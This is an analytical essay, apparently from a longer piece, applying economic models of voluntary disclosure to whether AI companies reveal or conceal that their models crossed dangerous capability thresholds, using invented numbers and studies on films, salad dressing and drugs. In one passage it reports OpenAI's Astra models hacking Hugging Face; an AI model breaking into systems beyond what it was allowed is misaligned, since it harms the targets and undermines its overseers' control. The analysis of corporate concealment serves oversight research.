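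They find that firms tend to reveal or conceal their prospects depending on which gives higher average gross profits across firms with good and bad prospects. Investors' terms have little effect on this average, because if investors learn which firms are good, the good firms get better terms and the bad firms get worse ones, and these effects roughly cancel out. The competitor's response does not cancel out. Suppose half of all firms have good prospects, and a competitor that can identify a good firm will cost it $30 million, but one that cannot tell good firms from bad will stay away. Concealment then saves firms $15 million on average. In many such cases all firms choose the same financing, so outsiders learn nothing from that choice.

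This model is about financing choices, not publishing test results, so it applies only loosely to AI companies. But it shows why a firm might hide news that investors would welcome.

### When the company cannot predict the reaction

Bond and Zeng (2022) show in *Silence is safest* that a firm that can publish its information may stay silent if it dislikes risk and does not know what its audience wants.

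Suppose a firm that publishes its news is equally likely to be worth $90 million, if its audience likes the news, or $10 million, if its audience dislikes it. If the firm stays silent, either audience will value it at $47 million, because both dislike the uncertainty. Publishing is worth $50 million on average, so a firm that cared only about the average would publish, but one that dislikes risk may prefer the certain $47 million.

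A firm with milder news might be worth either $55 million or $45 million if it publishes. The average is again $50 million, but the firm risks much less, so it will probably publish. The firms that stay silent are therefore those with the most extreme news. Bond and Zeng's *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites a study of business schools which found that top schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and middling schools the most likely.

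In their model, firms at both extremes stay silent. With AI, only the dangerous extreme is likely to divide audiences, since a weak AI model alarms nobody. But companies with weak models also stay silent, because they have no threshold crossing to declare, so a company with a dangerous model can hide among them. It couldn't if every company with a weak model said that the model had crossed no threshold.

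Bond and Zeng's model also predicts that firms disclose less if the rules require them to disclose to everyone. A company might privately tell a government about an ability that it would not announce. Google's framework allows this because it commits the company to informing only governments. If the public hasn't heard that a model crossed a threshold, that is therefore weak evidence that officials haven't heard either.

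### When does declaring pay?

The table below uses invented numbers to combine these considerations for a company that knows its model has crossed a threshold. In each row, the company gains prestige by declaring but has to pay for safeguards, and there is an even chance that the government will be alarmed and impose a further loss. If the company stays silent, it skips the safeguards but runs a 10% risk of exposure. It would lose 20 if exposed, so its average loss from silence is 2.

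| Threshold | Prestige | Safeguards | Cost of an alarmed government | Declare, government calm | Declare, government alarmed | Declare, average | Stay silent, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10 | 5 | 6 | +5 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 4 | 4 | −3 | −7 | −5 | −2 |
| Research automation | 10 | 4 | 14 | +6 | −8 | −1 | −2 |

With these numbers, the company declares a cyber crossing, because even if the government is alarmed, the company ends up better off than it would on average by staying silent. It hides a biological crossing, because declaring leaves it worse off than silence even if the government stays calm. For research automation, declaring is slightly better on average, but a company that dislikes risk may stay silent to avoid the −8.

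Cyber ability carries the most commercial prestige because defenders will pay for the same skills that make a model dangerous. Anthropic's partners wanted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws.

Declaring that a model may have reached a biological threshold mostly costs a company money. Few paying customers want help turning a known pathogen into a weapon, but a company whose model might give such help has to pay for protections like those Anthropic added for Claude Opus 4.

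A company that can automate its own research gains prestige and a strong pitch to investors, but governments may fear that it will lose control of the process. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI published two posts that, according to Fortune (2026), covered both the pace of its model development and the risks of building more powerful models ever faster.

Companies have nevertheless declared biological crossings. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that, after Anthropic's precautionary declaration, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The table suggests two reasons why a company might declare despite the loss. One is a higher risk of exposure. If the risk rises above 25%, a silent company loses more than 5 on average and does better to declare. A competitor's declaration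 may raise the risk that far, because outsiders will start asking about similar models.

The other reason is that the company may already have built the safeguards, in which case their cost is the same whether or not it declares. Declaring a biological crossing then costs only 1 more on average, while silence still costs 2. Companies should therefore be more willing to declare once their safeguards are in place, and most tempted to stay silent before then, when the danger is greatest. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August is a counterexample, because the company was still strengthening Astra's protections at the time.

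A company can also reduce what it loses by declaring if it weakens its framework. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that no longer has to pause has less reason to hide a crossing, so with weaker commitments the public may learn about more dangerous models but would have less protection from them.

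These differences between thresholds affect how much silence should reassure an outsider. Suppose companies would declare 90% of cyber crossings but only half of biological ones, and would never declare a crossing that has not happened. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.1 for cyber and 0.5 for biology. If an outsider initially puts the chance that a model has crossed each threshold at 25%, silence should lower that estimate to about 3% for cyber and about 14% for biology.

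## When should silence be read as bad news?

Silence is reassuring if companies usually declare the thresholds they cross. But economists have a well-known argument that a firm that could easily prove good news, and doesn't, probably has bad news. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each develop a version of this argument. Economists call the process unravelling, because one firm after another discloses.

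### Five firms and a threshold

Suppose five AI companies each have a new model with a safety margin from 1 to 5. A margin of 5 means the model is far below the threshold for biological weapons, and a margin of 1 means it has reached the threshold. Outsiders know there is one company at each level, but not which company is at which level. Each company can publish its margin, with proof, or stay silent, and each wants its model to look as safe as possible.

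If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume the average margin, 3, for every company. The companies with margins of 4 and 5 publish because it makes them look better. The silent companies then have margins of 1, 2 and 3, so outsiders lower their estimate for each to 2, and the company with a margin of 3 publishes. That leaves two silent companies with an average of 1.5, so the one with a margin of 2 publishes as well. Only the company whose model has reached the threshold is still silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it has.

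The number of firms doesn't matter. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof for firms whose values are spread over a continuous range. Suppose outsiders value every silent firm at P. Any firm worth more than P will publish, so the silent firms are all worth P or less, and less than P on average. Outsiders have overvalued them and must lower P. The same argument rules out every value of P except the lowest that any firm could have.

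Grossman shows that the argument also works for a seller with no competitors. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

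By the same reasoning, a company that says its model is below a threshold but gives no test results is probably only just below it. In the five-firm example, outsiders would assume a margin of 2. A company with a margin of 5 therefore has a reason to publish its results.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman conceals is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom suggests that the same kind of model could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

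Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a company ran twenty tests of a model and could report only five, a reader should assume that the other fifteen results were no more reassuring than the worst of the five.

### What the argument needs

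Unravelling depends on several premises:

- Outsiders know that the firm has the information.
- Publishing costs nothing, and outsiders can check what the firm publishes.
- All firms want to make the same impression on the same audience.
- The audience assumes the worst about anything a firm leaves out.

AI companies meet these premises only in part. If a company's framework requires it to test a model before release, outsiders can be fairly sure that it has results for a released model. They can be much less sure about an unreleased model, and if they don't know it exists, they can't notice that an all-clear is missing. Even a company with plenty of results may be unsure which side of the threshold its model is on, as Anthropic nearly was about automated research, and that uncertainty would be an innocent explanation for its silence.

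A company can publish an all-clear in one sentence, although the evidence behind it may be expensive to produce or may reveal secrets. Outsiders will find the claim harder to check. Grossman's argument covers claims that anyone can verify for free, such as the weight of a diamond. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody has said what "best" means. A claim that a model gives novices no "meaningful" help with a biological weapon has the same problem. Milgrom goes further and assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but outsiders usually can't tell which tests an AI company ran and didn't report.

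The five companies in the example all want to look safe, which is roughly right for biological weapons. With cyberattack, companies may prefer to look capable, so unravelling can run in the opposite direction. The company with the most capable model boasts about it, the next most capable follows, and the companies that stay silent are the ones with weak models.

Silence may not mean bad news when a company has competitors. Smith points out that firms tend to withhold good news that would also encourage their competitors, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. An AI company that had found a cheap way to train a much more capable model might keep quiet for the same reason.

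For silence to be bad news, the audience also has to care about what the company could say. Milgrom's model also allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom sets this outcome aside as unnatural, since a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information about a purchase. The outcome seems less far-fetched for AI. Many customers probably choose a model for its price and usefulness, and the people whom a biological attack would harm are mostly not customers. If nobody would act differently because an all-clear was missing, a company would gain little by giving one. A government or large customer that insisted on an all-clear would give companies a reason to speak.

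### Which statement is missing?

A company that stays fully silent has neither given an all-clear, saying that its model is below the threshold, nor declared that the model has reached it. The missing all-clear makes a crossing more likely if safe companies can easily prove that they are safe, while the missing declaration makes a crossing less likely if companies usually declare them. Whether full silence is bad news therefore depends on which of the two statements outsiders had more reason to expect.

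The table shows this with invented numbers. An outsider initially thinks there is a 25% chance that a model has reached a threshold, then finds that the company has given neither a declaration nor an all-clear. In this example, no company makes a false statement.

| What companies usually do | If the model has reached the threshold | If the model is below the threshold | Likelihood ratio of full silence | Chance of a crossing after full silence |
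|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove safety, but rarely declare crossings | 20% declare, 80% stay silent | 90% give an all-clear, 10% stay silent | 8 | 73% |
| Declare crossings, but rarely give all-clears | 90% declare, 10% stay silent | 10% give an all-clear, 90% stay silent | 0.11 | 4% |
| Both | 90% declare, 10% stay silent | 90% give an all-clear, 10% stay silent | 1 | 25% |

The same silence can thus raise an outsider's estimate to 73% or lower it to 4%. When companies reliably make both kinds of statement, silence is rare, and outsiders learn nothing about the threshold from it. They might still wonder what went wrong, for example whether the company tested the model at all.

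An outsider who looks only for declarations can revise their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose companies prove safety but rarely declare crossings, as in the top row. If the outsider knows only that a company has made no declaration, they should lower their estimate of the probability that it is above the threshold from 25% to 21%, because 80% of companies above the threshold make no declaration, compared with 100% of those below it. If they then learn that the company has given no all-clear either, they should raise the estimate to 73%.

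Outsiders can judge a company's silence against its promises or its habits. A frontier model from Meta without the promised risk rating would be a warning sign. If Google released a major model without its usual test results, people could reasonably ask why, even though Google never promised the public those results. If a company has never published safety results, outsiders have no such habit to compare its silence with.

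### An all-clear that nobody can check

The table assumes that a company whose model is above the threshold cannot falsely report that it is below. In practice, the company might lie, or its tests might have missed the capability.

Suppose safe companies behave as in the top row, with 90% giving an all-clear and 10% staying silent. Of the companies whose models have reached the threshold, 20% still declare it, but now 60% give a false all-clear and only 20% stay silent. The likelihood ratio of full silence falls from 8 to 2, so silence raises the outsider's estimate from 25% to 40% instead of 73%. An all-clear would prove safety if outsiders could check it, but here it lowers the estimate only to 18%.

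The effect may then get stronger, because safe companies have less reason to pay for tests if the resulting all-clear earns them so little trust. If half of the companies that would have given an all-clear, safe and unsafe alike, stay silent instead, the ratio for silence drops to about 0.9, and outsiders learn almost nothing from it. Unravelling requires safe companies to separate themselves from dangerous ones, and they can't do that with a statement that dangerous companies can make just as easily.

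How bad a sign silence is depends on the penalty for a false statement. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, Jiang distinguishes statements that must be true if a manager makes them at all, statements a manager can make falsely without penalty, and statements a manager can make falsely but with some penalty. An AI company's all-clear, its statement that its models have not crossed a dangerous threshold, probably belongs in the third group. An independent tester or a former employee might expose a false one, and the company could then lose customers' trust or face a lawsuit. Outsiders should give an all-clear more weight, and be more suspicious when it is missing, if exposure is more likely and would hurt the company more.

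A threat of punishment can deter lies but not honest mistakes, which are hard to avoid because it is harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A fair test in which a model breaks into a well-defended network proves that it can, but even after a hundred failures, someone with better tools or instructions might still get it to succeed.

It is usually easier to verify that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold than that it hasn't. For biological weapons, this works against unravelling, because companies would like to prove that their models haven't crossed it. For cyberattack, it helps unravelling, because a company that wants to look capable can let outsiders test its model, as the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview.

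Grossman offers a partial solution for sellers whose claims nobody can check. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI company could similarly promise to pay a large sum if independent testers showed, within a year, that its model had an ability the company had ruled out. This would work only if the testers had good access to the model. Waiting for a catastrophe would be a poor substitute for testing, because catastrophes are rare and the company might be unable to pay for the damage.

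### Do people read silence this way?

People are often not suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret it using a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so receivers had good reason to distrust silence. But receivers' actions and reported beliefs suggested that many distrusted it too little, at least without repeated feedback.

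The senders understood their audience better. Jin and colleagues also asked them how they expected receivers to act, and their answers were accurate on average. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to these expectations, which is consistent with senders withholding bad news because they expected it to work.

Unravelling can stop early if some outsiders are naive. In the five-company example, suppose the companies with margins of 1 and 2 are silent. Half of the outsiders correctly estimate the average silent company's margin at 1.5, but the other half assume that silent companies are as safe as the average of all five, which is 3. The average estimate is then 2.25, so the company with a margin of 2 does better by staying silent, and outsiders can't tell it apart from the company whose model has reached the threshold. With these numbers, this happens whenever more than a third of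 outsiders are naive.

#### Films that critics could not see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they don't, which is called a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics later rated these films about 32 percentile points lower, on average, than the ones they had seen in advance.

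Filmgoers who reasoned as the theory predicts would have expected this and stayed away. But in *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 of these films and found that cold openings went with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office. They adjusted for differences between the films, including critics' ratings, genre, and spending on production and advertising. Fans also rated the withheld films lower afterwards, as one would expect if they had hoped for something better.

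The premium may not come entirely from naive filmgoers, because studios choose which films to withhold and may pick those that gain most from it. Brown and colleagues warn they have no evidence that the relationship is causal, and note that an acclaimed film would probably not earn more if its studio hid it from critics. However, an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found a 15% premium in American cinemas and none in foreign markets or DVD sales. We would expect this if silence misled people only until the reviews came out.

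The draft also estimates that filmgoers reason only one or two steps ahead. A filmgoer who reasons no steps ahead treats a missing review as an accident and assumes the film is average. If all filmgoers did this, studios should withhold every below-average film from critics. Studios withheld far fewer, so they seem to have overestimated how suspicious their audience was.

#### Salad dressing

Nutrition labels come closer to meeting the theory's assumptions than AI safety results do. A manufacturer can measure the fat in its salad dressing, the label is cheap, and anyone with a laboratory can check it. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses labels and supermarket sales data to compare the American market before and after a law made labels mandatory.

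Before the law required labels, every low-fat dressing already had one, but most fattier dressings did not. Unravelling had begun as the theory predicts, but it stopped partway. Mathios found that the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Shoppers could tell that an unlabelled dressing was probably not low in fat, but they couldn't tell whether it was moderately or extremely fatty. Once labels were required, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, so some shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about dressings without labels.

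If unravelling stops halfway even for salad dressing, it will probably stop earlier for AI models, where the facts are less certain and much harder to check. Outsiders should therefore not assume that a silent company has the most dangerous model possible. But the same evidence suggests that the public tends to treat silence as neutral when it is somewhat bad news.

#### What feedback does

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. Outsiders seldom get that feedback about AI companies. They may learn months later, or never, that a silent company had a dangerous model. They also have only a handful of cases to learn from, each involving a different model and perhaps a revised threshold.

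Companies get more feedback than the public does. Each time they release a model, they can see how customers, journalists and officials react to what they published and what they left out. Film studios seem to have learned from similar feedback. They withheld about 6% of films from critics from 2000 to 2005 and about 18% from 2006 to 2009, and Brown and colleagues suggest that they may have been learning how little filmgoers read into a missing review. If AI companies learn in the same way, they could discover that silence does them little harm well before the public learns to be suspicious of it.

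## Why can a company with bad news stay silent?

Unravelling can stop even when nobody is naive. A company with a dangerous model can stay silent without revealing the danger, as long as some companies with safer models are silent too. Economists have two standard explanations for why those companies would stay silent. Proving safety may cost more than it is worth, or a company may not know how safe its model is.

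A more general version of the five-company example shows how each explanation works. Each company has a model with a safety margin v between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. Outsiders value a company at its true margin if it publishes proof, and at the average margin of the silent companies if it doesn't. Each company wants the highest valuation it can get. A model with a margin below 0.05 has crossed a capability threshold, so before any company publishes, an outsider should put the chance that a given model has crossed it at 5%.

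### When proof is expensive

In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, c, to the unravelling argument. In *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), he considers the most compelling case to be a firm whose competitors could use what it publishes. For an AI company, c would also include the price of testing.

Suppose companies publish if their margin is above some cut-off t and otherwise stay silent. The silent companies then have margins between 0 and t, so outsiders value each of them at t/2. A company exactly at the cut-off ends up with t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't. These must be equal, because otherwise companies near the cut-off would change their minds:

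t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.2. A company with a margin of 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after paying for proof, but it gets 0.1 by staying silent. A fifth of all companies stay silent. Silence is bad news because it raises the chance that a company's model has crossed the threshold from 5% to 25% (0.05/0.2), but three in four silent companies have models that have not crossed it. If c is 0.5 or more, no company publishes, so silence carries no information.

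Outsiders value silent companies correctly on average, so publishing only moves value from one company to another, and the proof costs money. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. With c at 0.1, four in five companies pay for proof, which costs 0.08 per company on average and leaves the average valuation before costs at 0.5. For the same reason, AI companies might welcome an industry habit of publishing little about safety, although the public would lose the information.

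#### Good news and bad news have different costs

In Verrecchia's model, the cost falls on companies with good news to prove, whereas the paused training and extra monitoring that OpenAI accepted for Astra burden a company that admits bad news.

Expensive safeguards give a company a reason to hide a crossing, but it can hide only because some safer companies don't find an all-clear worth paying for. If all-clears were free and easy to check, unravelling would expose the company however much the safeguards cost. Cheaper proof would therefore expose dangerous companies even if declaring a crossing remained just as costly. Halving the cost of an all-clear, c, to 0.05 lowers the cut-off to 0.1 and raises the chance that a silent company has crossed from 25% to 50%.

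Whether companies stay silent also depends on which of them face the highest cost of proof. Verrecchia gives an example in which unravelling is complete despite a cost. A firm knows that demand for its product will be strong, but if it says so, a competitor will produce more and push down the price. The better the news, the more the firm loses by sharing it. In the safety example, suppose proof costs each company a fifth of its margin. A company at the cut-off would get 0.8t by publishing and 0.5t by staying silent, so it would always publish, and the cut-off would fall to 0. Proof costs the companies with the worst news almost nothing, so the cost doesn't keep them silent.

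With AI, the cost of proof probably runs the other way, rising as a model gets closer to the threshold. A few automated tests may be enough to clear a weak model, while a model near the threshold may need laboratory studies and trials with human experts, and even those can leave doubt. Suppose the cost is 0.2 for a company with a margin of 0 and falls steadily to zero for a company with a margin of 1. The average cost is 0.1, as before, but the cut-off rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 because companies close to the threshold now have the highest costs.

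The model also assumes that outsiders know what proof costs and how much each company gains by looking safe, both of which are hard to judge for an AI company. If customers cared half as much about safety, the same tests would cost twice as much relative to the benefit, and the cut-off would double. An outsider who overestimates how much customers care about safety will therefore treat silence as stronger evidence of bad news than it is.

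### When the company may not know

Ronald Dye proposed the other explanation in 1985, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed it. In this model, publishing is free, but a company knows its margin only with probability q, and a company that doesn't know its margin can't prove that it doesn't. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that has no news.

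Suppose again that companies publish if they know their margin and it is above t. Two groups stay silent. A fraction 1 − q of all companies don't know their margin, which is 0.5 on average. A fraction qt know that their margin is below t, and their average is t/2. The average margin of all silent companies is therefore:

[(1 − q) × 0.5 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A company at the cut-off gets t if it publishes and this average if it doesn't, so the two must be equal. Multiplying out gives:

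qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The total share of silent companies, (1 − q) + qt, then simplifies to √(1 − q), which makes it easy to work out what silence implies for different values of q.

| Chance that a company knows its margin (q) | Cut-off (t) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that know their margin | Chance that a silent company has crossed |
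|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% | 78% | 22% |

A small doubt about whether companies know their margins lets a surprising number of them stay silent. Even if 99% of companies know, those with margins below about 0.09 stay silent. This cut-off falls slowly as the share of companies that know, q, rises, because it depends on the square root of 1 − q. When q is 0.99, that square root is still 0.1.

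Outsiders also could not judge silent companies much more harshly without making a mistake. Smith notes that the equilibrium value of silence is the lowest that any disclosure policy could produce. When q is 0.8, silent companies have an average margin of 0.31. If companies hid less, a larger share of the silent ones would be ignorant, which would raise the average. If they hid more, some of the extra silent companies would have margins above 0.31, which would also raise the average.

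Smith suggests using the cost model when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model when outsiders can't be sure managers have it, as with clinical trials that produce results at unknown times. The cost model therefore fits most released AI systems, and Dye's fits unreleased ones.

### If the only question is yes or no

Safety frameworks mostly depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold rather than by how much, so a two-outcome version of Dye's model is more useful here. Let p be the chance, before any evidence, that an AI model has crossed the threshold. A company that knows its model has not crossed it always proves this, and every other company stays silent.

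Take 100 companies, with p at 0.3 and q at 0.8. Thirty have models that have crossed, and all of them stay silent. Of the other 70, 56 know that they are safe and prove it, which leaves 14 silent because they don't know. So 30 of the 44 silent companies have crossed, or 68%. The general formula is:

P(crossed | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The likelihood ratio of silence is 1/(1 − q), which is 5 in this example. If q were 0.5, the ratio would be 2 and the chance of a crossing would be 46%. Six of the 30 companies aren't hiding anything, because they don't know that their models have crossed. Their models are just as dangerous to the public, but only the other 24 companies could have declared a crossing.

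In the formula, q matters only for safe companies, because companies whose models have crossed stay silent whether they know it or not. An outsider therefore needs to estimate how likely a company with a safe model is to be able to show that it is safe. Smith notes that Dye's model also covers a manager who has the information but can't convey it credibly. If 80% of safe companies know that they are safe, but only half of those can prove it, the relevant q is 0.4, and silence raises the chance of a crossing only from 30% to 42%. Since it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, this lower figure may often be closer to the truth.

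Several other assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, a company knows either everything or nothing, but an AI company usually has some evidence and some doubt. It can say so in a precautionary declaration, which the model leaves out. The model also treats ignorance as a matter of chance, though a company can avoid running the tests that would show that a threshold had been crossed.

Most importantly, the model predicts that no company will ever declare a crossing, but several have. Smith says that managers in general often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. If half of the 24 companies that know about a crossing declared it, 18 of the 32 companies still silent would have models that had crossed, or 56%. If all 24 declared, the only silent companies would be those that don't know whether their models have crossed, and the estimate would return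 to 30%.

### Silence that goes on

A silent company may still be testing, but that explanation becomes less likely as the silence continues. Suppose that in each month, a company with no results yet has a 20% chance of getting them, and that safe companies publish as soon as they can while the others stay silent. If the chance that a company's model has crossed a threshold starts at 30%, it rises to 35% after one month of silence, 62% after six months and 86% after a year. Outsiders can make this calculation only if they know that the model exists and when testing began.

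*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) models a firm that may learn two facts about its value at different times. If the firm publishes one but not the other, outsiders' estimate of the unpublished fact can only stay the same or fall as time passes, because the firm has had longer to learn it. An AI company that publishes its cyber results but not its biological results would face growing suspicion about the biological ones.

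They also find, less intuitively, that a firm that publishes a single fact late is valued at least as highly as one that publishes the same fact early, so lateness alone is no reason to suspect a reassuring result. The late firm said nothing at the start, so if it already knew the other fact then, that fact must have been bad enough to hide. This makes it less likely that the firm knew the other fact at all, which in the model outweighs the possibility that the hidden news is worse.

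### When outsiders may find out

So far, a company has faced no penalty for hiding bad news. A published promise to report threshold crossings changes that only if breaking it harms the company. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of obeying even a legal duty to disclose.

*No news is good news* gives the example of Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline. In 2007, a medical journal published a study linking the drug to heart attacks. Four employees told the US government that the company had concealed two of its own earlier studies. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered the withheld information.

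In that paper's model, outside evidence of a firm's bad news arrives at random, and if the firm hid the news, it then pays a penalty. The average cost of hiding is the rate at which such evidence arrives multiplied by the penalty. If an AI company had a 3% chance of exposure each month and would lose $500 million if exposed, hiding that it had crossed a dangerous capability threshold would cost it an average of $15 million a month.

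The threat of exposure makes silence more reassuring, but can't make it completely reassuring. If every company with a dangerous model disclosed it, outsiders would fully trust silent companies, and a company with a dangerous model would then have a lot to gain by staying silent. In the theoretical model, companies end up disclosing bad news only some of the time.

No penalty, however large, eliminates concealment if exposure depends on people who choose whether to investigate. The paper considers a whistle-blower who has to spend money to investigate a firm and earns a reward for finding concealed news. If no firm concealed anything, investigating would always lose money, so nobody would do it, and firms could then hide bad news safely. The whistle-blower tends to investigate firms with poor past performance that have been silent for a long time.

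#### Do outside tests make companies more open?

Independent testing can make a company either more or less willing to publish. In *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020) add an outside analyst to Dye's model, who sometimes discovers a firm's value and always reports it. The analyst's effect on the firm's disclosure depends on whether the analyst tends to discover what the firm already knows.

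In the earlier case, q is 0.8 and the cut-off is 0.31. Suppose an outside tester publishes the margins of half of the companies that know their margins and none of the companies that don't. The chance that a company the tester hasn't reported on knows its margin then falls from 80% to 67%. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad news, and the cut-off rises to 0.37. If the tester instead publishes the margins of half of the companies that don't know theirs and none of the others, that chance rises from 80% to 89%, and the cut-off falls to 0.25.

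Frenkel and colleagues find that the public is better informed overall in both cases, because the analyst's reports add more information than firms stop publishing. A penalty for firms that the analyst catches withholding information leads them to disclose more, though never everything.

Government testers who repeat a company's own tests are likely to find what the company already knows. If the testers publish no warning, the company's silence will seem more innocent, and it may have less reason to publish its results. Users who discover new ways to bring out a model's abilities are more likely to find something the company missed.

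Rumours are less helpful than tests. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) find that firms disclose less when there are outside reports that may be false. In their basic model, a report can be accurate only if the firm itself has the information, so outsiders who conclude that a report is false also think it more likely that the firm knows nothing. This makes the firm's silence look innocent. A leak about an AI company's secret model might have the same effect, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was real.

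### Bad news about everyone

News about the whole industry can also affect when a firm discloses. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study when a firm will publish information if related public news is coming and outsiders don't know whether the firm has anything to disclose. They find that bad public news can trigger immediate disclosures, while good news slows them down.

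A firm can't take back what it has published. If it waits, it may benefit from good public news, and if the news is bad, it can still publish afterwards. In a summary with the same title, Acharya explains that firms therefore publish later than they would if no news were coming, and that there may be an "information blackout" before the news arrives.

The safety example shows why bad news about a whole generation of models can lead some companies to end their silence. If we ignore the benefits of waiting and q is again 0.8, companies that know their margin is below 0.31 stay silent. Suppose an incident then reveals that this generation is more dangerous than people thought, with margins of at most 0.5. Outsiders would then assume that a silent company has a much lower margin, so the cut-off for staying silent would fall by half, to about 0.15. Companies with margins between 0.15 and 0.31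 would now look better if they published, and more than a third of the silent companies would do so at once.

Good news does not have this effect. If outsiders had instead learned that every margin was above 0.5, no more companies would have published, because all those that knew their margins would already have done so.

The companies that speak up after bad public news have poor results, but not as poor as outsiders now fear. Jung and Kwon observe that such a company was probably withholding those results before the news came out.

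In this example, companies whose models have crossed the threshold stay silent even after the incident because they have nothing reassuring to publish. An incident could still lead companies to declare crossings for two other reasons. First, most frameworks have more than one threshold. If people fear that a company's model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, the company may look better by declaring that the model has reached only High. Second, outsiders examine similar models more closely after an incident, as they do after a competitor's declaration, so hiding a crossing becomes riskier.

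We should therefore expect companies to make declarations mainly after incidents and after competitors' declarations. The few known cases fit this prediction. Other companies acknowledged possible biological dangers after Anthropic did, and OpenAI made its precautionary declaration about Astra weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face.

Competing companies tend to reach similar abilities at similar times, so their declarations would cluster even if each company announced every threshold crossing immediately. A company can also learn something about its own models from an incident. If OpenAI announced its finding about Astra as promptly as it said, the Hugging Face incident did not force the company to reveal a result it had been withholding.

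Test dates could help distinguish between these explanations. If a company declares after an incident that it has crossed a threshold, but ran the tests well before the incident, it was probably withholding the results. If the tests are new, it may have only just found out. Strategic silence should also lead to more announcements after alarming news and fewer after reassuring news. Similar rates of technical progress would not produce this pattern.

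## Can a company avoid learning that a threshold was crossed?

In Dye's model, a company's ignorance is a matter of chance. In practice, a company decides how often to test an AI model, which tests to run and how hard to try to bring out its abilities, so it partly controls whether it learns that a threshold was crossed. If it has promised to report only the crossings it knows about, it can keep that promise and still avoid reporting one by not running the tests that would reveal it.

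### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. A firm can hide a bad result if disclosure is voluntary. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish any result it has, but it doesn't have to test.

Suppose a company's new model has a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold. The company gains $100 million if outsiders are sure the model is below the threshold, nothing if they are sure it is above, and $70 million if they put the chance of a crossing at 30%. A test costs $10 million and always gives the right answer. As in the two-outcome version of Dye's model, 80% of companies can run the test.

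If disclosure is voluntary and every company that can test does so, 68% of silent companies have models that have crossed the threshold, and silence is worth about $32 million. A company that tests has a 70% chance of finding that its model has not crossed, and disclosing that result is worth $68 million more than silence. If the model has crossed, the company can hide the result. The test is therefore worth about $48 million on average, so the company runs it.

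If disclosure is mandatory and companies obey, outsiders know that a silent company hasn't tested. They put the chance that it crossed the threshold at 30%, so the company gains $70 million by staying silent. A company that tests has a 70% chance of gaining $100 million and a 30% chance of gaining nothing, which also averages $70 million. But the test costs $10 million, so the company does better not to run it.

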